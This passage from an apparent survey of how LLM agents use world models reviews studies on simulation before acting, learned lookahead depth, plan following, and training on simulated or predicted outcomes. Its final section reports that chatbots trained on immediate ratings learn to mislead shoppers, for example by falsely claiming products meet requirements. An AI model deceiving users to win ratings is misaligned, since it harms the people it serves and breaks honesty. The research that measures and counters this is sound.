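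Forced simulation lowered average success for all nine models, but the rules of the test account for much of this. An agent had 15 turns per task, and every simulation used one. When forced to simulate, GPT-5-mini spent on average 9.7 of its 13.3 turns in the simulator and 3.6 on real moves, compared with 7.2 turns on real moves when it had no simulator. GPT-4o-mini was left with less than one turn for real moves per navigation task. Qian and colleagues' own figures therefore show that forced simulation left agents fewer turns to act, although they saw no meaningful difference in the number of steps between conditions.

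GPT-5 was an exception in FrozenLake, which it could finish with turns to spare. Its success rate there rose from 77% without a simulator to 89% with an optional one and 91% when it had to simulate. There were only 64 tasks, but this is what one would expect of an agent that can use accurate predictions when it has enough turns to simulate.

Simulating rarely is therefore not always a mistake. An agent with only 15 turns has few to use on simulation, and a simulation doesn't help if it can't change the agent's choice. Success rates alone aren't enough to show that GPT-5 simulated too rarely. Researchers would have to find the moments when a simulation would have led it to a better action, and check whether it asked for one then.

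### Three ways to misuse a prediction

Qian and colleagues also examined cases where the result differed with and without the simulator. They labelled 60 by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched theirs in 82% of the 60. They sorted the failures into three kinds.

One kind of mistake is in what the agent asks the simulator to do. The agent may simulate unnecessarily, fail to simulate a risky step, or describe the action too vaguely for the result to be useful. Often it tests only the option it already prefers. Suppose the kitchen robot asks a video model to show smoke drifting out of an open window. It will probably get a convincing clip of that and become more confident about opening the window, without having compared it with using the fan.

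The agent may also misread the result. This was the main problem with the picture questions, where an unclear request produced an ambiguous clip and the agent drew a wrong conclusion from it. Wan2.1's frames also sometimes contained errors, so the simulator contributed to the failures on these tasks.

In the interactive tasks, agents failed mainly because they did not turn predictions into action. They simulated, changed their plan, simulated again and made no progress, or they repeated the same moves. Agents succeeded less often in tasks where they ran more simulations. Qian and colleagues take repeated simulation requests as a sign of confusion, which is plausible. But harder tasks would also prompt more requests, and each request left fewer turns to act.

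They suggest that an agent should propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results, so that it can find out whether its first idea was wrong. In other experiments, a program sets up this comparison for the agent. Chen and Chen note that when Chae and colleagues showed language models the true outcome of each candidate action, the models chose the right one far more often. Those models didn't have to phrase a request or decide what to simulate and when to stop. The contrast suggests that agents struggle more with managing simulations than with reading a clearly presented outcome, though the two studies also used different tasks.

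Qian and colleagues tested nine models, all now old, and left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. No one seems to have repeated the study with the models of late 2026, and Chen and Chen still cited it in November 2026 as the evidence that agents rarely use an accurate simulator well. Newer models show signs of doing better. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked its own simulators in the ARC-AGI-3 games, though that test didn't measure whether it simulated at the right moments.

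### Learning how far to look ahead

Developers can also train an agent to make this decision. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a trade-off: short simulations miss later consequences, while long ones require far more computation. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, the agent chooses before each action how many steps to simulate (K), from zero, which means acting at once, up to a fixed maximum. A separate language model, trained on records of the environment, predicts a single rollout of K steps. The agent reads the rollout, considers whether it shows progress or a problem, and picks its real action.

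In the simpler version, a prompt asks the agent for the number K. In the other version, training sets it in three stages:

1. For each step in a record of expert behaviour, the world model imagines futures of different lengths. A program labels the step with the depth that best helps the agent predict the expert's action, after a penalty for depth.
2. The agent learns to imitate the expert's action when given the imagined future of that depth. A small added component learns to predict the depth itself.
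3. The agent practises in the environment and learns from reward. It loses 0.2 points for each imagined step and 0.01 for each real one.

The rule in the first stage is a rough version of the value of computation. If a* is the expert's action, s the present state and τₖ an imagined future of k steps, the program chooses the k that gives the highest:

log p(a* | s, τₖ) − λk

Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.50 without imagining anything, 0.70 after one imagined step and 0.75 after two. With a penalty of λ = 0.2 per imagined step, the scores are −0.69, −0.56 and −0.69, so the label is one step. If the agent already gives the expert's action a probability above 0.82, no improvement from imagining can make up for the penalty, so the label is zero. This case corresponds to the example of the robot with the book on its papers.

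The rule has a weakness because the imagined futures in this stage follow the expert's own actions, so they may help the agent predict the expert's action by revealing the action itself rather than its consequences. The third stage could correct such errors, since reward there depends on what happens in the environment.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the agent, the fully trained version solved 88.6% of 140 household tasks in ALFWorld. Without the third stage, practice with reward, it solved 71.4%. On science tasks, removing that stage lowered success from 59.7% to 46.0%. The team concludes that practice with reward is crucial for learning when to imagine. But this stage also trains the agent's actions, so it remains unclear how much of the gain came from choosing well how far to look ahead. An agent that had only imitated experts, without simulating, solved 70.7% of the household tasks, one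 task fewer than the version without the third stage. Lookahead with depths learned by imitation therefore added almost nothing on those tasks.

Comparing the adaptive agent with agents that always look the same number of steps ahead tests its choice of depth more directly. With a fixed depth, success peaked at three steps and then fell, while the amount of computation kept rising. The world model's predictions also became less accurate with each further step. The adaptive agent did better than agents with any fixed depth and used fewer tokens. It also beat agents that picked a depth at random, although in the comparison of trained agents, the random agent had not received the reward-based training.

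The untrained version solved 41.4% of the household tasks, compared with 28.6% for RAP's tree search and 19.3% for an agent that reasoned and acted without a world model. Even a small model can apparently benefit somewhat from choosing how far ahead to simulate. But simulation is still slow. The trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per decision and spent a median of 7.8 seconds imagining. Its developers also had to set the penalty for each imagined step by hand, and a different penalty would suit a task where mistakes are permanent.

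### Do agents carry out the plan they choose?

A simulation is wasted if the agent ignores the plan it leads to. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using three newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

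Before starting a task, a model chose one of four ways to plan. It could follow a fixed list of steps, revise the list after each step, split the task into subgoals for separate workers, or try several plans and keep the best. The study calls the last option search, and it carries out each plan in the environment instead of simulating it.

In one condition, each agent wrote a plan and then acted step by step with the plan in its prompt. A program counted the plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in the agent's actions in the right order, even with other actions in between. The agents followed 22% to 27% of their plans in ALFWorld, 28% to 45% in Mind2Web, 12% to 25% in SWE-bench and 42% to 68% in WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

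These figures don't show that the agents were wrong to depart from their plans. An agent that finds the mug on the table has good reason to skip opening the cupboard. Whether an agent has followed a plan is also partly a matter of opinion. The two human judges didn't agree with each other very often, and the program agreed with them at about the same rate.

The effect on success is more informative. In another condition, a program controlled the sequence of work, so that an agent that had chosen subgoals really did work through them. These are the success rates in ALFWorld:

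| How the agent worked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, with no plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Step by step, with its plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| A program enforced the way of planning the model chose | 72.1% | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| A program enforced the best single way of planning on every task | 91.8% (search) | 79.6% (search) | 60.0% (subgoals) |

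Enforcing the plan helped a lot, but just having it in the prompt helped little. The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks. Part of the 91.8% comes from extra attempts, because search runs several plans and keeps the best. Search still beat three independent step-by-step attempts, judged the same way, by 12 to 38 points in ALFWorld. The benefit doesn't depend on search, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 84.0% of the tasks when it always used subgoals.

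The models were poor at choosing how to plan. Oota and colleagues compared each model's choices with a policy that used each of the four ways of planning as often as the model did, but assigned them to tasks at random. The model's choices did no better on any benchmark. More reasoning before the choice didn't reliably help, and it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success in ALFWorld from 72.1% to 65.6%. Showing the model a few example tasks paired with suitable ways of planning then raised it to 81.2%, but this helped much less on the other benchmarks.

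A perfect choice among the four ways would have gained little, though. In ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the other three ways solved many tasks that the best single way failed. But repeating that best way three times came within 2.7 percentage points of a perfect choice. In environments like these, developers can test the options in advance and use the best one throughout, so the agent doesn't have to decide.

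## Can simulated experience be turned into learned knowledge?

An agent that simulates before every action is slow, and it may misuse the results. Developers can instead run the simulations during training, so that the agent learns from them and later acts without simulating anything. One way is amortised planning, as in the chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates. Another is to train the agent on simulated experience as if it were real.

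### Dyna

Richard Sutton described this idea in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). A typical Dyna agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes a real action a in state s, then observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It uses this result to update Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward from taking that action in that state.
3. It uses the same result to update its world model.
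4. It imagines more actions and results with the world model, and updates Q from these as well.

In a common version, the update for both real and imagined results is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each result moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor ten steps long that has a reward only at the end. All its estimates start at zero, and α is 1. The first walk changes only the estimate for the last step, because no earlier step leads to a reward or to a state the agent already values. The second walk changes the estimate for the ninth step, and each later walk reaches one step further back, so the agent needs ten walks to learn the whole route. A Dyna agent that remembers the corridor after one walk can work backwards from the end and correct the other nine estimates with nine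 imagined steps.

A kitchen robot could practise in thousands of simulated kitchens, including many with the rare combination of a draught, loose papers and a spill. But however much it practised, it would not learn where its owner had left a mug. If papers never blew about in the simulator, it would also learn to treat opening the window as always safe.

Developers of language-model agents have adapted the idea in several ways:

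| Training method | What the agent learns from | Does it have to simulate when it acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in a simulator | Rewards for its actions in a simulated environment | No |
| Predicting observations | Real results of actions, which it learns to predict | No |
| Writing forecasts | Summaries of what happened later in recorded tasks | Yes, it writes a short forecast before acting |

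### Practice inside a simulator

Qwen Team trained its simulators on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, search engines, phones and other software. It then tested whether another model could improve by practising in them. The first test used OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, files and schedules, which had not been part of the simulators' training. From a small set of real OpenClaw records, the team created 4,000 simulated tasks with different starting conditions and goals. A language model with 35 billion parameters practised on these tasks and then took two benchmarks:

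| Where the agent practised | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The middle row is a control. Both agents practiced in a simulator, but only the one whose simulator was specially trained improved much, so the gain probably depends on how well the simulator imitates the environment.

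In a test with software tools, an agent that practised in a good simulator improved on both benchmarks only when the simulator was instructed to create particular difficulties, such as occasional errors and incomplete results. Ordinary simulated practice changed the agent's score from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon and from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. After practising with the added difficulties, it scored 36.1 and 33.8. The researchers based the instructions on successful runs by stronger agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the simulator's prompt also described hidden facts about each task. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what those agents had discovered about the tools.

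To train a search agent, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of a few hundred invented facts. One contained a ranking of smartphone makers in 2029, with real brands but invented models. The agent had to search because it couldn't answer from memory. It was also less likely to confuse the invented facts with real ones. On WideSearch, which asks agents to fill in tables with facts from the real web, its score for individual table cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger model's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

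An agent that practised with a live search engine reached only 45.6 in the same number of training steps. But the two agents must have practised on different questions, since the fictional ones have no answers on the real web. The simulator also had instructions to leave full answers out of its search summaries. The agent that practised with it learned to open more pages (4.0 per task, up from 2.5), while the live-web agent learned to open fewer (1.5). The simulated practice may therefore have been better designed for this benchmark, and a developer could probably design similar practice with a real search engine by shortening its summaries.

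All these benchmarks tested the agents outside the simulator. This matters because an agent can learn behaviour that works only in the simulator, like many of the plans in the imagined Diplomacy games.

### Learning to predict what actions do

Agents can also learn from the real results of actions they would normally avoid. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with records of experts completing tasks. At each step, the agent proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, and a program carried them out. On a flight-booking site, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The team trained the agent to predict the results of both its alternatives and the expert's actions, and then to imitate the expert. This training needed no rewards, and the agent didn't have to predict results when it later acted.

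The team also tested a method called self-reflection. The agent compared the results of the two actions, wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better, and learned to produce the explanation along with the action. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Environment | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
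| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (travel plans) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (web tasks) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Prediction training outperformed imitation in all eight environments and for all three models tested, although the gain on WebArena-Lite was only about six tasks. In unfamiliar ALFWorld settings, it raised success from 63.3% to 78.1%, which suggests that the agent learned something more general than the experts' routes. Self-reflection helped most with travel planning, where an agent must satisfy several constraints at once.

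Part of the benefit may come from seeing the rejected actions rather than from learning their results. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, without showing it what any of them led to. It reached 82.8% in ALFWorld and 53.1% in WebShop, improving about half as much as it did with prediction training. The comparison is rough because the preference training was unstable, and the team reported the best result from before training broke down.

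An agent that learns from rewards produces the necessary records anyway, since each action is followed by a new observation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, added a second training goal, which was to predict that observation. The table shows success rates with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and GiGPO:

| Model and method | ALFWorld, rewards only | ALFWorld, with prediction | WebShop, rewards only | WebShop, with prediction |
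|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

Every agent improved, but in ALFWorld the gain shrank to one point for the best agent. Prediction may be most useful when an agent still succeeds too rarely to learn much from rewards. Lu and colleagues built this assumption into their method by giving prediction a weight of 1 − (average reward / maximum reward), which falls as the agent improves.

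They also had to stop the agent from wasting effort on unpredictable details, such as product codes. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual training method adjusts that token's score with strength 1 − p, so it changes the scores of the least predictable tokens most. Their method uses p(1 − p) instead, which is one hundredth of the usual strength for a token with a probability of 1%.

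Qwen Team prepared a 35-billion-parameter model for agent tasks by training it to predict the results of single actions, with no practice in using tools. When tested directly after this training, the model fixed 67.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 64.5%, and its score on Claw-Eval rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

This model still simulated when it acted, often predicting results in its chain of thought. On a set of terminal tasks, the share of these predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would fix the problem and kept trying variations until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before looking up any route, so the model added the address to the list of recipients, which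 worked.

The team presents the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better results. The mail-server example fits that explanation, but the same training could have improved the model's reasoning and its predictions separately.

### Learning to write forecasts

An agent that writes a short forecast before it acts needs no separate simulator, but it may learn the format of a forecast without learning to predict. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found this problem in a model with 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to write a forecast before each action, giving what it expected to happen, a few keywords and its confidence. More than 98% of its forecasts had the right format, but it averaged 37.4 on search questions, compared with 38.2 for a model fine-tuned without forecasts. After both models had also learned from rewards,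 the forecasting model scored 47.0 and the other 46.1, and the two scored the same on competition maths problems. Two other models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, also gained little or nothing from forecasting on search questions.

The researchers call this a format-capability gap, and their remedy has three stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model trains on about 200 billion tokens of agents' records, some of which contain inserted forecasts. DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, wrote the forecasts after seeing what really happened next.
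2. The model then learns from a few thousand examples to write a forecast in a fixed format before each action.
3. Finally, it learns from rewards for completing the task, for naming keywords that later appear in the record, and for stating its confidence accurately.

The confidence reward is I − (q − I)², where q is the agent's stated chance of success and I is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. For any given chance of success, the agent gets the highest average reward by stating that chance accurately. If the true chance is 60%, an agent that states 60% gets an average reward of 0.36, while one that states 90% gets 0.27.

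| Training | Search questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Usual early training, no forecasts | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Usual early training, forecasts added later | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Usual early training, plus the early-experience method | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Early training with forecasts, but none written later | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Early training with forecasts, then forecasts with ordinary rewards | 49.1 | 28.4 |
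| All three stages | 50.6 | 29.5 |

All these agents also learned from rewards at the end. The fourth row suggests that the new early training helps only if the agent keeps writing forecasts. But that agent had learned to expect a forecast before each action, so it may have done worse only because the format changed. The forecasts also included plans from a larger model, which could help the agent even if it never learned to predict anything.

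The forecasts are closer to plans than to detailed predictions. For a question about the birth year of a clown who co-founded a theatre company, the forecast is to find the co-founder's name and then look up the birth year. DeepSeek V3.1 had instructions to leave out names and facts that appear only later in the record, so the training examples are generic. Removing the keyword reward lowered the search score by just half a point. A stricter test would give the agent forecasts from other questions, similar to the shuffled notes that Chen and Chen used when agents chose actions.

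### Does training on the right predictions matter?

If agents improve because they learn what actions do, training them on the wrong results should remove most of the gain. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which argues that world modelling is essential for effective planning. In the original method, a model reads the history and an action, then predicts the next observation. It receives a reward of 1 if another program judges the prediction similar enough to the real observation, and 0 if not.

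Che and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld. The first received the usual rewards. The second received rewards for matching a real observation from a different point in the training data. The third received rewards of 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability.

They then had each agent attempt every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@64 is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in 64 attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. A high pass@64 therefore means that the agent can solve many of the tasks, but not necessarily reliably.

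In one version of the test, the prompt listed the actions available at each step. In the other, the agent had to write a valid action itself.

| Training | pass@1, actions listed | pass@64, actions listed | pass@1, not listed | pass@64, not listed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 45.8% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
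| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% | 27.3% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% | 52.8% |

When the available actions were listed, training on true observations raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, by 26 points. Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but still raised pass@1 by 23 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 19. Correct observations therefore helped somewhat, but they account for only a small part of the gain. When the agents had to write their own actions, the one trained on true observations did worst of the three.

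The untrained model had basic faults that all three kinds of training reduced. Even with the actions listed, 63% of its steps led to no executed action, compared with 14% to 20% after training. About a quarter of its steps repeated earlier ones, falling to 2% or 3% after training. The trained agents also considered alternatives more often before choosing. These changes probably explain much of the improvement, although the study doesn't establish why random rewards produce them.

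The model can still learn something useful about predicting under either control. A mismatched observation still comes from ALFWorld, so the model earns rewards for predictions that resemble what usually happens there. It can learn about the environment in general this way, but not what a particular action does. Random rewards contain no such information, but the model's predictions improved anyway. Even so, it mattered which predictions earned the rewards. When the researchers randomly reassigned the rewards among predictions for the same situation, pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true observations and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones.

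The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, but every agent succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, too few for a useful comparison of pass@1. On VisualWebArena, random rewards raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 70 to 80 out of 201, while pass@1 rose by only about one point. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with about 7 billion parameters. A current model that rarely writes an invalid action would gain less from this kind of practice, so correct predictions could account for a larger share of its improvement.

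The audit is most relevant to Qwen-AgentWorld's warm-up, which was also compared with a model that had no such extra training, although that model was far more capable at the start. The early-experience and co-training agents outperformed agents that had already learned to act from experts or rewards, so fixing basic faults is less likely to explain their gains. None of these studies trained a version on mismatched observations, which would have shown how much the correct ones contributed.

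Che and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Gupta and colleagues (2025). Training a model to predict the states of a Rubik's cube improved its internal representation of the cube, and models with better representations gained more from later training on rewards. Solving the cube depends on tracking its exact state through every turn, whereas an agent in ALFWorld can often succeed by trying sensible places and not repeating itself.

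Newer methods focus prediction on what most helps the agent decide. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent first states what it understands about a situation and what it is unsure of, and training then concentrates on those points. Across several environments, this worked better than predicting whole observations. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a separate world model predicts the result of each candidate action during training, and the agent learns from how much each result is expected to improve its chance of success.

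### Learning from simulated effects on people

Simulated experience can also teach a chatbot how its advice will affect someone. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people rate advice before they find out how well it worked, a chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead simulated what would happen after the conversation, then collected the rating. In their main test, a shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. A language model playing the shopper decides what to buy, a simulator reveals whether the product meets the requirement, and the shopper then compares two chatbots' services. The chatbot learns from 10,000 such comparisons and doesn't simulate anything when it later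 talks to customers.

Both methods estimate how well things will turn out for the shopper, but they use different beliefs about the world:

value before the outcome = Σ b(s) × U(s)

value after a simulated outcome = Σ p(s) × U(s)

U(s) is how well the shopper's decision turns out in state s, b(s) is the probability the shopper gives to that state after the conversation, and p(s) is the simulator's probability. The chatbot can raise the expected value of U under b by changing the shopper's beliefs, for example by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution. It can't change p this way as long as the simulator doesn't use the conversation to estimate facts about the product. Even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no reason to mislead the shopper about the product.

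The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, randomly assigning each person to one version. The benefit to the buyer was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
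| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed that one chatbot was misleading them. Outcomes were easy to simulate in this setting because a table listed every product's features and the outcome followed directly from the purchase. The effects of career or health advice may take years to appear, and they depend on much that no table contains. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases will need more adaptive simulations.
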